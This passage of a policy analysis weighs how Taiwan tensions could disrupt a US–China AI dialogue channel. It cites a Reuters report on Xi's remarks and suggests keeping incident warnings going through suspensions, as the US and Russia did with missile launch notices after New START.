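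Taiwan would be a harder test, since it led to most of the earlier suspensions. Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* reports that on 19 November Xi urged the United States to do the "right thing" on the island to avoid major setbacks. Keeping the AI channel under Bessent and He, who also run the trade talks, may protect it when China next cuts off military contacts, but could expose it to trade disputes. The two governments could agree now to keep incident warnings going even if they suspend the wider dialogue, much as the United States and Russia kept announcing missile launches after Russia suspended New START.
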